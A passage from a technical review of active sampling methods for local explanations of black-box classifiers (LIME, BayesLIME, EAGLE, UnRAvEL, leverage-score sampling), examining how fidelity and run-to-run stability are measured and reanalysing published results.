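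Farquhar and colleagues suggest making a deterministic rule random by either replacing the maximum with a softmax or picking uniformly with a small probability and following the rule otherwise. The second method restores unbiasedness but gives most queries almost no weight. If an explainer picks uniformly 10% of the time from pools of 1,000, the uniform picks get weights near 10 and the rule's own picks get weights near 0.001, so only about 50 of 500 queries have much weight.

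A gentler preference can do much better. In the cubic example without a kernel, the explainer could draw perturbations with probability proportional to z², which favors the ends but still samples points nearer the middle. The fitted slope is then 0.71 without correction, and importance weights proportional to 1/z² return it to 0.6. The standard deviation of the weighted slope over repeated runs is 0.26/√N, against 0.32/√N for uniform draws, so the explainer needs about a third fewer queries for the same precision and still estimates the line that the user asked for.

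### Leverage scores

Drawing in proportion to z² is a case of *leverage-score sampling*. The leverage of a perturbation is

π(z) zᵀM⁻¹z

where M is the average of π(z)zzᵀ over the whole neighbourhood. The formula has the same form as EAGLE's score, with M⁻¹ in the place of V. A leverage sampler draws at random in proportion to this score and divides by the selection probability in the fit, whereas EAGLE takes the maximum and doesn't divide. With the random version, theory guarantees a squared error close to that of the best linear fit for any black box, linear or not, once the number of queries is somewhat larger than the number of features.

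Christopher Musco and Teal Witter (2024) applied this idea to KernelSHAP in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*. Like LIME, KernelSHAP fits a weighted linear surrogate to masks, but its weights come from game theory. A mask that keeps s of the d features on gets the weight (d − 1)/(C(d, s) · s · (d − s)), where C(d, s) is the number of masks of that size. If the fit uses these weights and includes every mask, the coefficients are *Shapley values*, which divide the prediction among the features according to their average contributions. Musco and Witter proved that on the order of d log d queries are enough for accurate estimates.

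A mask with s of the d features on has leverage 1/C(d, s), so the masks of each size have a total leverage of 1. The sampler therefore picks a size between 1 and d − 1 with equal probability, then a random mask of that size. With ten features, 22% of its draws have exactly one feature on or exactly one off. If the explainer drew masks in proportion to KernelSHAP's weights, that figure would be 39%.

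Leverage-score sampling is almost the procedure that LIME's text sampler already uses. Its distribution is fixed, because the explainer can compute every leverage before its first query and the black box's outputs don't change them. It brings the benefit of well-spread queries without the bias, but gives up adaptivity. It finds the best line efficiently, but it can't help if that line describes the black box poorly.

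### Designs that guard against bias

The statisticians George Box and Norman Draper (1959) studied the same problem in experiments where the fitted polynomial has too low a degree. They split the average squared error over a region into a part from noisy measurements and a part from the wrong model, called bias. They found that when both parts matter, the best design is usually very close to the one that minimises bias alone. A deterministic black box has no measurement noise, so their advice applies even more strongly.

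Minimising the bias means matching *moments*, so that the averages of z², z⁴ and so on are the same over the queries as over the neighbourhood. In the cubic example, two queries at −0.775 and 0.775 are enough. Because the square of 0.775 is 0.6, a line through their outputs has exactly the slope that uniform draws approach as their number grows. With the kernel, the matching distance is 1.22w, somewhat farther than the w that EAGLE's rule picks.

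This design uses the fewest possible queries, but it depends on knowing what kind of curve to guard against. For f(z) = z⁵, the same two queries give a slope of 0.36, while the best line has a slope of 0.43. The number of moments also grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features have 1,540 different cubic terms, including products of two or three features, and a design that protects against all of them needs many queries. Random draws from the neighbourhood match every moment on average, which is a good argument for this simpler method.

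### Bayesian design when the model is wrong

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have tried to modify expected information gain itself to protect against errors in the assumed model. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) replaces the assumed noise model with a loss function and derives the *Gibbs expected information gain*. This method performed about as well as standard Bayesian design when the assumed model was right and tended to do better when it was wrong.

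*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal et al., 2026) treats experimental design as a game. The experimenter chooses a design, and an adversary then picks the worst data-generating process within a set distance of the assumed model. The solution is a more cautious measure of information with a parameter α between 0 and 1, where 1 means full trust in the model. The experimenter also updates beliefs less strongly after each observation.

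For a linear model with normal noise, they derive the robust gain in closed form. Applied to a single query in the local surrogate, it becomes

½ log(1 + α · π(z) zᵀVz)

This is EAGLE's gain multiplied by α, which is the same for every candidate and so doesn't change the ranking. Over a longer run, weaker updating changes V as a stronger prior would, but when there is only one feature, V doesn't affect the choice. In the cubic example, the robust rule still queries the endpoints. Its interval would be wider, but centred on a slope that is wrong for the neighbourhood.

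The paper's regression test doesn't cover this kind of failure, because the mean of the outputs was still a straight line, even though the noise had heavier tails than the model assumed. Extreme queries are a good choice when the mean is linear. The most informative designs had errors of about 0.25 at every value of α, while random designs had errors between 0.46 and 0.68.

*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) deals with a model whose mean has the wrong form, which is the local explainer's problem. It splits a fitted model's squared error on a test distribution into three parts: the error of the best model of the chosen form, the fitted model's distance from that best model, and an interaction between the two. In the cubic example without a kernel, 0.023 of the endpoint line's error is the best line's own error, and the other 0.053 comes from the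 distance between the two lines. The interaction is zero, as it always is for linear regression when the best line is defined on the test distribution.

Tang and colleagues point out that expected information gain has no term for how well the queries represent the test distribution. They multiply it by a factor that is higher when the new query makes the whole set of queries look more like a sample from that distribution. In the cubic example, such a score would start to favour the middle of the interval after a few endpoint queries.

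They tested it by fitting a straight line to data from a quadratic curve. Queries that were both representative and informative gave a lower error than either random queries or queries chosen for information alone. A third version, which also favours places where the fitted model disagrees with a second model trained on the same data, had the lowest error. That addition is meant to exploit the interaction term, but the interaction is zero for a straight line, so the improvement here must have come from a fit closer to the best line. In two further tests, on locating sound sources and timing blood samples, the third version had the lowest error even though its queries were the least representative, so representativeness can't be the only thing that reduces error.

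The method's settings trade its aims off against one another, and Tang and colleagues don't yet have a principled way to choose them. The method also requires the test distribution, which in many experiments is a guess. For a local explainer, the test distribution is known from the start because the user's neighbourhood and kernel define it.

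## What do the experiments show about fidelity?

Researchers have judged actively sampled explanations by three different measures:

- the surrogate's error against the black box on fresh perturbations, which played no part in the fit
- the distance between the surrogate's coefficients and those from a very large number of queries
- the surrogate's own estimate of its error, which the explainer calculates from the queries it has already made

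Only the error on fresh perturbations measures fidelity in the usual sense. The distance measure shows whether the coefficients have stabilised, but a linear surrogate with stable coefficients can still fit a curved black box badly. The surrogate's own estimate needs no extra queries, but it can't reflect behaviour that the explainer never queried.

The measures can give very different results, as they do for the loan applicant's two surrogates. Suppose the neighbourhood consists of A, B, C and D, all equally likely.

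| Queries used | Mean squared error at those queries | Distance from the many-query coefficients | Mean squared error over the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.016 | 0 | 0.016 |
| A, C, D, E | 0 | 0.18 | 0.032 |

The second surrogate looks perfect by its own estimate, yet it has twice the error over the neighbourhood.

A surrogate's own estimate of its fidelity is too optimistic even when the queries are drawn at random. If the misfit behaves like noise, a linear surrogate with 20 coefficients fitted to 100 queries has an error about 20% below that of the best linear surrogate on those queries, and about 25% above it on fresh ones.

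### BayesLIME: distance from a reference

Slack and colleagues used the distance measure to check focused sampling for bias. The black box was VGG16, an image classifier. They cut each ImageNet photograph into 20 super-pixels and computed a reference explanation from 10,000 random perturbations. They then measured the L1 distance to that reference (the sum of the absolute differences between coefficients).

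Focused sampling came within 0.1 of the reference after 300 queries, while random sampling took more than 450. At around 1,000 queries, focused sampling was about 0.06 away, or 0.003 per super-pixel.

If focused sampling led to different coefficients, the distance would stop falling once it reached the size of that difference. A rough calculation shows no sign of this. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so the reference should be about 0.02 from its limit. Allowing for that, an unbiased method that is 0.1 away after 300 queries should be about 0.057 away after 1,000, which is close to the measured distance. This calculation could still miss a bias of 0.02 or 0.03.

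The test can't show whether a linear surrogate suits VGG16, because the reference is linear too. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not accurately capture a highly non-linear black box.

Masks are also an easy case for focused sampling. In the cubic example, the bias came from repeatedly querying the ends of the interval. With coin-toss masks, predictive variance tends to be highest when about half the super-pixels are on, as they are in most random draws. After many random queries, and ignoring the locality weights, about four in five masks have expected scores within 6% of each other. The result may not carry over to numerical tables, where candidates can lie much farther out. A high softmax temperature would also keep the bias small by making the choice nearly random.

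### BayesLIME: the surrogate's own estimate

Slack and colleagues also propose P(ε = 0) as a proxy for explanation quality. This is the height, at zero, of the estimated distribution of the gap between surrogate and black box. It is a density, not a probability, so it can exceed 1. With more than a few dozen queries, it is close to 0.4/s, where s² is BayesLIME's estimate of the misfit. For example, it is about 2 when s² is 0.04 and about 4 when s² is 0.01.

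In a test on 100 photographs of French bulldogs, with 2,000 queries per photograph in batches of 50, the curve for this value levelled off within a couple of hundred queries with focused sampling, but took over 1,000 with random sampling.

For random draws, the final height of the curve indicates how well the best line fits, because s² approaches that line's squared error. For focused sampling, s² approaches the error at the perturbations it selects most often, which may differ from the error over the neighbourhood. In the cubic example, P(ε = 0) is 4.0 after 100 endpoint queries and about 2.4 after 100 uniform draws, although the endpoint line is less accurate. The bulldog curves therefore show only that focused sampling settles early. The evidence that it settles on roughly the right explanation comes from the L1 test.

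In a small user study, Slack and colleagues hid the parts of 15 images of handwritten digits that BayesLIME or LIME had rated most important, then asked 31 people to guess the digits. People were wrong 30.7% of the time with BayesLIME's parts hidden and 25.7% of the time with LIME's, which suggests that BayesLIME found more informative parts. But for each image, the researchers ran each method with different numbers of perturbations, from about 3 to 3,000, and kept one explanation. They used P(ε = 0) to choose it for BayesLIME and a fidelity score for LIME, so the study also compares two ways of choosing among runs. The parts that people need to recognise a digit may also differ from those the classifier uses.

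### US-LIME and the decision boundary

US-LIME samples near both the instance and the decision boundary, mainly to raise fidelity. Saadatfar and Kiani Zadegan report that, on tabular data, it remained stable and had higher fidelity than LIME, BayLIME, S-LIME and LS-LIME, an earlier method that also samples around the boundary. They also varied the kernel width and the amount of data, and found that US-LIME's fidelity didn't depend on the width.

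How much this advantage matters depends on where the test points lie. Test points near the boundary would favour US-LIME, since it fits its line there, while points spread over a wide neighbourhood would favour a method that samples widely. The result on kernel width may be unsurprising, because US-LIME discards distant samples before the fit, leaving fewer for the kernel to down-weight.

*ExpProof* (2025) evaluates BorderLIME, a related method that modifies LIME to seek out the decision boundary. BorderLIME consistently had higher fidelity than standard LIME when explaining neural networks. Raising the number of perturbations per explanation from 300 to 5,000 improved both methods. With 300 perturbations, switching the test points from a normal to a uniform distribution hardly changed the scores, so a lucky choice of test distribution is a less likely explanation for BorderLIME's advantage.

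### UnRAvEL: a comparison by eye

Saini and Prasad tested UnRAvEL on ImageNet photographs with the classifier ResNet-18, using 50 segments per photograph. They compared UnRAvEL's maps from 100 queries with LIME's maps from 100 and 10,000 queries, and with maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients inside the network to highlight regions. They judged UnRAvEL's maps to be semantically accurate and consistent with both Grad-CAM and LIME at 10,000 queries.

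This would be a hundredfold reduction, but they don't quantify the resemblance. Two maps can look alike because both highlight the main object, which is large and central in many ImageNet photographs. They could easily have quantified the resemblance, for example by counting how many of the ten highest-ranked segments the maps share.

Semantic accuracy is a poor test of fidelity. If a classifier recognises a boat mainly by the water around it, a faithful explanation highlights the water, even though that looks wrong to a person.

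Saini and Prasad also say that UnRAvEL beats its baselines on local fidelity, but their table of results measures only how much the explanations vary between runs. Their theorem concerns the difference between the surrogate's values at two points, one from UnRAvEL's local search and one from a global search, and it places no limit on the surrogate's error against the black box.

### Is EAGLE faithful to the black box?

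Neither the EAGLE paper nor its supplement reports the surrogate's error against the black box. Chugh and colleagues measured how similar repeated explanations are, using Jaccard scores and a metric that combines the signs and ranks of the coefficients. They also measured running time and how much the posterior uncertainty shrinks.

Like D-efficiency, most of the uncertainty measures don't depend on the black box's outputs. *A-efficiency*, for example, is the total variance of the coefficients before any query divided by the total after the last one. The widths of the credible intervals do depend on the outputs. In the examples from German Credit and Adult Income, EAGLE's intervals were narrower than those of BayesLIME and BayLIME. But narrow intervals can surround the wrong coefficients, as they did in the cubic example.

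Chugh and colleagues nevertheless describe their four tabular datasets as a benchmark for both stability and faithfulness. An earlier abstract on EAGLE, *Stable and Uncertainty-Aware Local Post-hoc Explanations Using Active Learning*, concludes that sampling by information gain yields explanations "faithful to the underlying black box model". The results in that abstract also concern only stability. EAGLE's explanations may well be faithful, but these experiments don't test whether they are.

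EAGLE's strong prior is one reason to want such a test. Its precision, the λ of the ridge penalty, equals the number of features, whereas BayesLIME's is 1. With 500 coin-toss masks over 20 super-pixels and the library's default kernel, a precision of 20 shrinks the differences between the super-pixels' coefficients by nearly a quarter, while a precision of 1 shrinks them by less than 2%. Even with the best possible selection of masks, the stronger prior would shrink them by almost a fifth. The sum of the coefficients hardly changes, so each one moves towards the average. This may not change the ranking of the features, and it can make repeated runs more alike, but it can also make the surrogate's predictions worse.

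### How much does the test neighbourhood matter?

Burger's tests on a small neural network show most clearly how a fidelity score depends on the choice of test points. For each of 50 instances near the decision boundary, Burger fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 normally distributed perturbations and tested it on 4,500 others.

| Distance from the instance | Share of test points | Mean squared error | Skill |
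|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

*Skill* is one minus the surrogate's error divided by the error of a constant prediction. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one only as accurate as the constant prediction scores 0. Weighting the three regions equally would raise the same surrogates' overall error from 0.054 to 0.079. An acquisition rule that moves queries inwards or outwards could therefore look better or worse depending on how the tester weights the regions.

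Burger used the Adult census data to compare LIME's own sampler with one that drew whole records from the instance's neighbourhood in the training data. On the 50 nearest held-out records, the mean squared error was 0.0172 with LIME's sampler and 0.0064 with the resampled records. An anomaly detector flagged 36% of LIME's perturbations as unusual, compared with 4% of the resampled records and 10% of real held-out ones. Testing on real records suits a user who wants to know how the model treats people similar to the applicant, but it would be less suitable for questions about unusual changes to the applicant's details. Burger cautions that the two samplers differed in several ways, so the gap can't be attributed to any single difference.

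Some perturbations are impossible data points. When Burger added normal noise to five numerical features of the Adult data, about 73% of the resulting points broke a physical constraint. Most of these had a negative capital gain or capital loss. Many people have zero for both, and symmetric noise then makes at least one of them negative three times out of four. Preserving the correlations between features didn't help, but resampling real records removed the problem.

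Neither focused sampling nor EAGLE's rule accounts for validity, so an active explainer can still query impossible inputs if its candidate pool contains them. A preference for distant candidates would probably make this problem worse for features such as age, where only large changes produce impossible values. An impossible perturbation doesn't necessarily make the surrogate less accurate, but it uses up a query on an input the user may not care about.

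Kernel width matters at least as much. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) scored surrogates on 50,000 fresh perturbations per neighbourhood, at widths from 0.1 to 4. The table gives the root mean squared errors for one of their black boxes, a naive Bayes classifier that uses 13 features to classify wines. LEMON draws perturbations directly from a ball around the instance, with the kernel built into the distribution.

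| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 1.0 | 0.258 | 0.224 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default for 13 features) | 0.652 | 0.303 |
| 4.0 | 0.848 | 0.282 |

LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's on average across all datasets, black boxes and kernel widths. Both methods fit linear surrogates, so much of the difference probably comes from where they sample. Tan and colleagues likewise attribute LIME's poor local fidelity partly to the distance of its samples from the instance. The test points give LEMON an advantage because they follow almost the same distribution as its perturbations, though this is also the neighbourhood that the kernel defines. LEMON fixes its sampling distribution in advance, so a large gain over LIME is possible without an acquisition rule.

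A black box's output usually changes little over a region as small as a width of 0.1, so even a constant prediction would have a small error there. The tiny errors at that width therefore don't show that the surrogates are good. *s-LIME* (2022), which describes a different method from S-LIME, warns that LIME's surrogate may degenerate as the width approaches zero. Skill scores would detect this, because a constant surrogate scores about zero at any width.

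### A fair test

A fair comparison would change only the sampler, because the surrogate also affects fidelity. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) improved fidelity on several tabular datasets by replacing LIME's usual surrogates with neural networks built from decision trees. Comparing UnRAvEL's Gaussian process with LIME's linear model would therefore reveal little about UnRAvEL's sampling.

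The test could work as follows:

1. Define one neighbourhood, including its kernel, before running any method.
2. Give every sampler the same features, surrogate, prior and number of black-box calls, and count the calls on candidates that a method later rejects.
3. Draw several thousand fresh perturbations from the neighbourhood, query the black box on them, and score every surrogate on this common set.
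4. Fit the same kind of surrogate, without a penalty, to a very large separate sample from the neighbourhood. Its error is close to the lowest that any surrogate of this form can reach.
5. Repeat the comparison over many instances and several budgets, and report the error near the instance as well as the average.

Model queries used for scoring and for the large reference sample don't count towards any method's budget. A method's *excess error* is its error minus the reference's error, which is the part that better sampling could remove. If a method has a low excess error with 100 queries but still has a higher one than random sampling with 5,000, its error falls quickly but it is biased. The comparison should include GLIME and leverage-score sampling as well as LIME, since both spread or localise their queries without an acquisition rule.

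The excess error also limits how much fidelity an active method can gain. If the misfit behaves like noise, all the weights are equal, and there is no penalty, then random sampling with d features and N queries has an expected excess error of about d/(N − d − 1) times the error of the best linear fit.

| Features | Queries | Excess error of random draws |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 69% |
| 20 | 100 | 25% |
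| 20 | 500 | 4% |
| 50 | 500 | 11% |

With EAGLE's budget of 500 queries, even perfect selection could therefore lower the squared error by only about 4% for 20 super-pixels and 10% for 50. The possible gain is much larger with very few queries. It is also larger with a narrow kernel, though GLIME would capture much of that gain with a fixed distribution.

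## Do actively sampled explanations vary less between runs?

Chugh and colleagues found that EAGLE's explanations varied less between runs than LIME's on all six datasets, usually by a clear margin. The evidence on the other two active methods is contradictory. Focused sampling and UnRAvEL each look much more stable than LIME in the papers that introduced them. In the EAGLE paper, focused sampling is about as stable as LIME on tabular data, and UnRAvEL is far less stable. The papers disagree partly because their measures respond to different kinds of change.

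### What do the measures reward?

Chugh and colleagues take the top five features from each run, compute the Jaccard similarity of each pair of lists, and average over all pairs and instances. Two lists of five can produce only six scores: 1, 0.67, 0.43, 0.25, 0.11 and 0, for five shared features down to none. Suppose three runs for the loan applicant agree on income, debt, age and savings, but the fifth feature is job tenure in two runs and postcode in the third. One pair scores 1 and two pairs score 0.67, so the average is 0.78.

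The score also depends on how many features there are to choose from. Two random lists of five features have an average similarity of 0.35 when drawn from 10 features, 0.15 from 20 and 0.06 from 50.

Jaccard similarity ignores the order of the five features and the signs of their coefficients. The combined consistency metric (CCM), which Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2024), in *SLICE*, introduced for images, covers both:

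CCM = (1 − ASFE) × ARS

ASFE, the *average sign flip entropy*, measures how much the sign of each feature's coefficient varies over repeated runs, and averages over the features. Each feature's entropy, in bits, is 0 if the sign never changes and 1 if it is positive in half the runs. ARS, the *average rank similarity*, compares the top feature of two runs, then the top two, the top three and so on, with rapidly falling weight. If income and debt always keep their signs and age is positive in nine runs out of ten, the entropies are 0, 0 and 0.47, and ASFE is 0.16. With a rank similarity of 0.90, CCM is 0.76.

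*Spearman's rank correlation* compares the entire ranking. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages it over pairs of runs. The table shows scores for two runs on an instance with ten features, using Bora and colleagues' setting for rank similarity.

| Difference between the runs | Jaccard, top five | Rank similarity | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second features swap places | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
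| Fifth and sixth features swap places | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Every coefficient halves | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With that setting, rank similarity mostly measures whether the top feature stays the same, while top-five Jaccard changes only when a feature enters or leaves the top five.

*Local Lipschitz stability* measures something else. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed it to test how much an explanation changes when the instance changes slightly. It is the largest value, over inputs x′ near the instance, of

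‖φ(x₀) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x₀ − x′‖

Lower values are better. For an explainer that samples at random, the ratio also includes variation between runs, because each explanation uses new perturbations. Suppose income's coefficient is 0.26 for our applicant and, purely by chance, 0.18 for a nearly identical one. This difference alone gives a ratio of 0.8 if the two applicants are 0.1 apart, and 8 if they are 0.01 apart.

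Unlike the other measures, the Lipschitz ratio depends on the size of the coefficients, so halving them all makes an explainer look twice as stable. It also depends on the width of the neighbourhood. For a version of LIME with normally distributed perturbations, Agarwal and colleagues proved that the ratio is at most the black box's largest gradient divided by twice the perturbations' standard deviation. Doubling the standard deviation halves this bound, however the explainer chooses its queries.

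### EAGLE's comparison

Chugh and colleagues explained 50 instances per dataset, with up to 500 queries per explanation. The black boxes were random forests of 100 trees for the four tabular datasets, a small convolutional network for MNIST's handwritten digits, and VGG-16 for ImageNet. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity of the top five features.

| Method | COMPAS | German Credit | Adult | Magic | MNIST | ImageNet |
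|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE | 0.802 | **0.775** | **0.822** | **0.785** | **0.861** | 0.825 |
| Tilia | **0.834** | 0.721 | 0.783 | 0.647 | 0.733 | 0.734 |
| BayLIME | 0.779 | 0.678 | 0.663 | 0.648 | 0.720 | 0.739 |
| LIME | 0.772 | 0.645 | 0.669 | 0.647 | 0.733 | 0.704 |
| BayesLIME (focused sampling) | 0.770 | 0.631 | 0.674 | 0.617 | 0.765 | 0.755 |
| GLIME | 0.635 | 0.546 | 0.559 | 0.624 | 0.519 | **0.920** |
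| US-LIME | 0.525 | 0.400 | 0.419 | 0.587 | 0.749 | 0.760 |
| UnRAvEL | 0.501 | 0.332 | 0.276 | 0.427 | 0.148 | 0.099 |
| DLIME | 0.409 | 0.121 | 0.155 | 0.352 | – | – |

On Adult, LIME's 0.669 would result if every pair of runs differed by exactly one feature, and EAGLE's 0.822 if nearly half of the pairs agreed completely and the rest differed by one. With 50 instances, that gap is about seven standard errors. On COMPAS, EAGLE leads LIME by 0.030, a little over one standard error. Comparing the two methods instance by instance might give a more precise result.

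Methods with a fixed sampling distribution score best on two of the six datasets. Tilia, which fits a shallow decision tree instead of a linear model, scores best on COMPAS and second best on German Credit and Adult. GLIME scores best on ImageNet by a wide margin but scores below LIME on the other five datasets, which suggests that its result depends heavily on how well its neighbourhood suits the data.

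SLICE also reaches high stability without an acquisition rule. It blurs super-pixels instead of blacking them out, and it drops any super-pixel whose coefficient might change sign. Bora and colleagues ran it 20 times per image on photographs from two datasets, with two classifiers, and its CCM was much higher than LIME's or BayLIME's. Blurring alone gave nearly all of the improvement. A blurred patch changes the classifier's output less than a black one, so the surrogate has less variation to misfit.

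DLIME's scores in the table are hard to explain. Its perturbations are not random, so repeated runs should score 1, as they did in Zafar and Khan's test. Here it has the lowest score on all four tabular datasets. Its score of 0.352 on Magic, which has ten features, is what random lists would get. Either this implementation of DLIME had a random step, such as clustering a random subset of the records, or the comparison varied something besides the perturbations. The same problem could affect other rows, so the smaller differences in the table may not be reliable.

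### BayesLIME: a 53% gain or a tie?

On the four tabular datasets, focused sampling averages 0.673 and LIME 0.683. Slack and colleagues had reported that BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, their Bayesian versions of LIME and KernelSHAP, were on average 53% more stable than the originals. They used the Lipschitz measure, with 40 test points, on COMPAS, German Credit, MNIST images of the digit 4 and ImageNet photographs of French bulldogs. The gain was significant in every comparison except BayesSHAP on German Credit.

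The disagreement can't come from the black boxes or the surrogate. Both papers use COMPAS and German Credit and explain random forests of 100 trees, whose accuracy is nearly the same in the two papers. BayesLIME's central estimate is the same ridge solution as LIME's.

But the tests also differ in batch size. Slack and colleagues used LIME's default number of perturbations (5,000 for tabular data) and set the batch size to half that number, so the surrogate's uncertainty guided at most two rounds of selection per explanation. The softmax temperature may have differed too, and at a high temperature, active sampling would be expected to tie with LIME.

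A 53% gain is also more than the method's query efficiency would suggest. In Slack and colleagues' ImageNet test, 300 focused queries were about as effective as 450 random ones, which should make the sampling error about 18% lower at equal budgets. Reducing the error by 53% would normally take 4.5 times as many queries, or 2.3 times as many if the 53% is instead a rise in the inverse of the Lipschitz ratio. The datasets and budgets differ, so the gains needn't match exactly. The Lipschitz measure also takes the largest ratio over many neighbours, so it mostly reflects the worst cases, where focused sampling may help most.

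### UnRAvEL: opposite results on the same dataset

Saini and Prasad report Jaccard distances, which are lower when explanations vary less between runs. On the Adult dataset, the distance was 0.288 for UnRAvEL and 0.520 for LIME. The next table shows these results as similarities, alongside those from the EAGLE paper.

| Adult Income | Saini and Prasad | Chugh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| UnRAvEL | 0.712 | 0.276 |
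| UnRAvEL with a linear covariance function | 0.598 | – |
| LIME | 0.480 | 0.669 |
| BayLIME | 0.476 | 0.663 |
| Queries per explanation | 100 | Up to 500 |
| Instances | 10 | 50 |
| Black box | Support vector classifier | Random forest |

LIME's higher score in the later test makes sense because more queries reduce sampling error, but the same reasoning makes UnRAvEL's lower score harder to explain. On Adult, which has 14 features, randomly chosen lists of five would score 0.23, so UnRAvEL's 0.276 means its top five features were hardly more consistent than chance. On MNIST, with 20 super-pixels, its score of 0.148 is no better than chance.

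The change of black box may explain the tabular results. A support vector classifier usually has a steady slope over the small region that UnRAvEL queries. A forest's output changes in jumps, so the Gaussian process may get little consistent information about which features matter. This wouldn't explain the image results, since VGG-16's output changes continuously.

Stability may also depend on how importance is scored. Saini and Prasad rank features by the Gaussian process's length-scales. If the fitting procedure leaves several length-scales at their upper limit, those features tie, and software may well break the tie by column order in every run. The features would then keep the same order across runs for a reason unrelated to their importance. A ranking by linear coefficients would not have this problem.

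UnRAvEL's scores mostly fall as the number of features rises, as chance agreement does, which fits nearly random lists better than a mix-up between distance and similarity. A mix-up is also possible, however. If 0.276 were a distance, UnRAvEL's similarity would be 0.724, very close to Saini and Prasad's 0.712, and DLIME's scores would look less strange.

Even in Saini and Prasad's tests, the standard version of UnRAvEL was the most stable only on the three classification datasets. On the two regression datasets, the version with a linear covariance function did best, with distances of 0.462 and 0.503, compared with 0.539 and 0.701 for the standard version and 0.664 and 0.687 for LIME.

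That linear version gives the fairer comparison with LIME and BayLIME, because all three fit linear surrogates. It was more stable than both on every dataset. However, UnRAvEL also explains a smaller neighbourhood than they do. A smooth black box is closer to linear in a smaller neighbourhood, so a linear surrogate fits it better and has less error that can vary between runs. A fixed distribution centred on the instance might improve stability as much.

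### One rule, two sets of scores

The 2025 workshop abstract on EAGLE, *Stable and Uncertainty-Aware Local Post-hoc Explanations Using Active Learning*, treats expected information gain and BALD as two separate rules, although they are mathematically the same quantity. It reports different results for them:

- BALD had the higher Jaccard similarity on COMPAS (0.886) and German Credit (0.787).
- Expected information gain had the higher similarity on Adult (0.794) and on a diabetes dataset (0.634).
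- On *relative input stability*, which divides the relative change in an explanation by the relative change in the input, BALD scored 0.84 and expected information gain 1.68. LIME scored 52.44. Lower is better.

Exact implementations of the two formulas would rank the candidates in every pool identically, so the differences must come from the code or from chance. Separate runs use different seeds and pools, which would produce small differences in either direction. An implementation of BALD that samples sets of coefficients and measures how much their predictions disagree would add random error to the scores.

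The noise term is another likely cause. The abstract describes BALD as selecting perturbations where the surrogate's predictions disagree most. Taken literally, this ranks perturbations by zᵀVz and omits the locality weight π(z), which enters BALD only through the noise. In the loan example, omitting the weight changes the choice from B to E.

If this is what happened, the COMPAS result suggests that much of the gain in stability may come from always taking the highest-ranked candidates, with the locality weight contributing little. A rule that ignores the weight ranks candidates exactly as focused sampling does, yet focused sampling trailed both of the other rules. The remaining difference would be that BALD takes the highest-scoring candidates, while focused sampling draws from a softmax.

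The twofold gap in relative input stability also shows how much that measure can vary between two versions of one rule. LIME's score is far outside that range. By the Lipschitz measure, expected information gain improved most on LIME on all five datasets, and focused sampling improved modestly. This agrees in direction with Slack and colleagues' result, so the choice of measure probably explains part of the dispute about BayesLIME. (Another version of the abstract names BayesLIME and UnRAvEL as the methods that EAGLE improves on.)

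### Does the prior make the explanations stable?

A prior can make repeated explanations more alike even when the queries are chosen no better. Zhao and colleagues used BayLIME to explain house-price predictions 200 times each and measured the agreement between rankings with *Kendall's W*, which runs from 0 to 1. With an uninformative prior, BayLIME was indistinguishable from LIME. With a prior taken from similar instances, agreement was higher, and it rose further when they made the prior ten times as strong relative to the data.

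In some settings, agreement between runs was high with very few queries, fell as the number of queries grew, and then rose again. The runs agreed early on because nearly all of each explanation came from the prior and almost none from the black box. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad".

A prior can also be designed to improve stability. *BELIEF* (Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, 2025) uses one designed to discourage sign flips, and it made the feature rankings more stable too.

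EAGLE's prior, by contrast, is centred on zero. If it shrinks every coefficient by the same proportion, rankings and signs don't change, so the Lipschitz ratio improves but Jaccard similarity and CCM don't. With on/off masks, though, the prior mainly shrinks the differences between coefficients, which can change the coefficients' signs.

Suppose an image has 20 super-pixels with an average coefficient of 0.030, and one super-pixel's coefficient is −0.005 in one run and 0.015 in another. If EAGLE's prior shrinks the differences from the average by nearly a quarter, the two estimates become 0.003 and 0.019, so both are positive. With BayesLIME's usual precision of 1, the lower estimate stays negative.

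Chugh and colleagues varied the prior on the tabular datasets while keeping EAGLE's acquisition rule. CCM rose with the prior's precision up to about 10d, where d is the number of features, and then fell at 100d on three of the four datasets. So the prior affects EAGLE's measured stability, but their default precision of d is below the most stable setting.

#### Did the other methods have the same prior?

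Chugh and colleagues write that BayesLIME uses the same Bayesian surrogate as EAGLE, and it seems to use the same strong prior too, because they report a D-efficiency of only 3.1 for BayesLIME on MNIST. With 500 coin-toss masks over 20 super-pixels and the library's default kernel, D-efficiency should be about 5 for a prior precision of 20 and about 77 for a prior precision of 1.

D-efficiency also measures the prior's influence, because its reciprocal is roughly the proportion by which the prior shrinks the coefficients in a typical direction. By this measure, the prior still shrinks BayesLIME's coefficients by about 10% on COMPAS, 27% on Adult and 41% on ImageNet after 500 queries.

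LIME's library uses a penalty of 1, and Chugh and colleagues don't describe a shared prior for LIME, GLIME or US-LIME. Differences between those methods and EAGLE may therefore reflect the prior as well as the sampling. Still, BayesLIME apparently has the strong prior and only ties with LIME on the tabular datasets, which is good evidence that the prior alone doesn't produce EAGLE's lead there. On images, BayesLIME scores 0.03 to 0.05 above LIME, and the prior could explain that difference.

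#### What else could explain EAGLE's lead?

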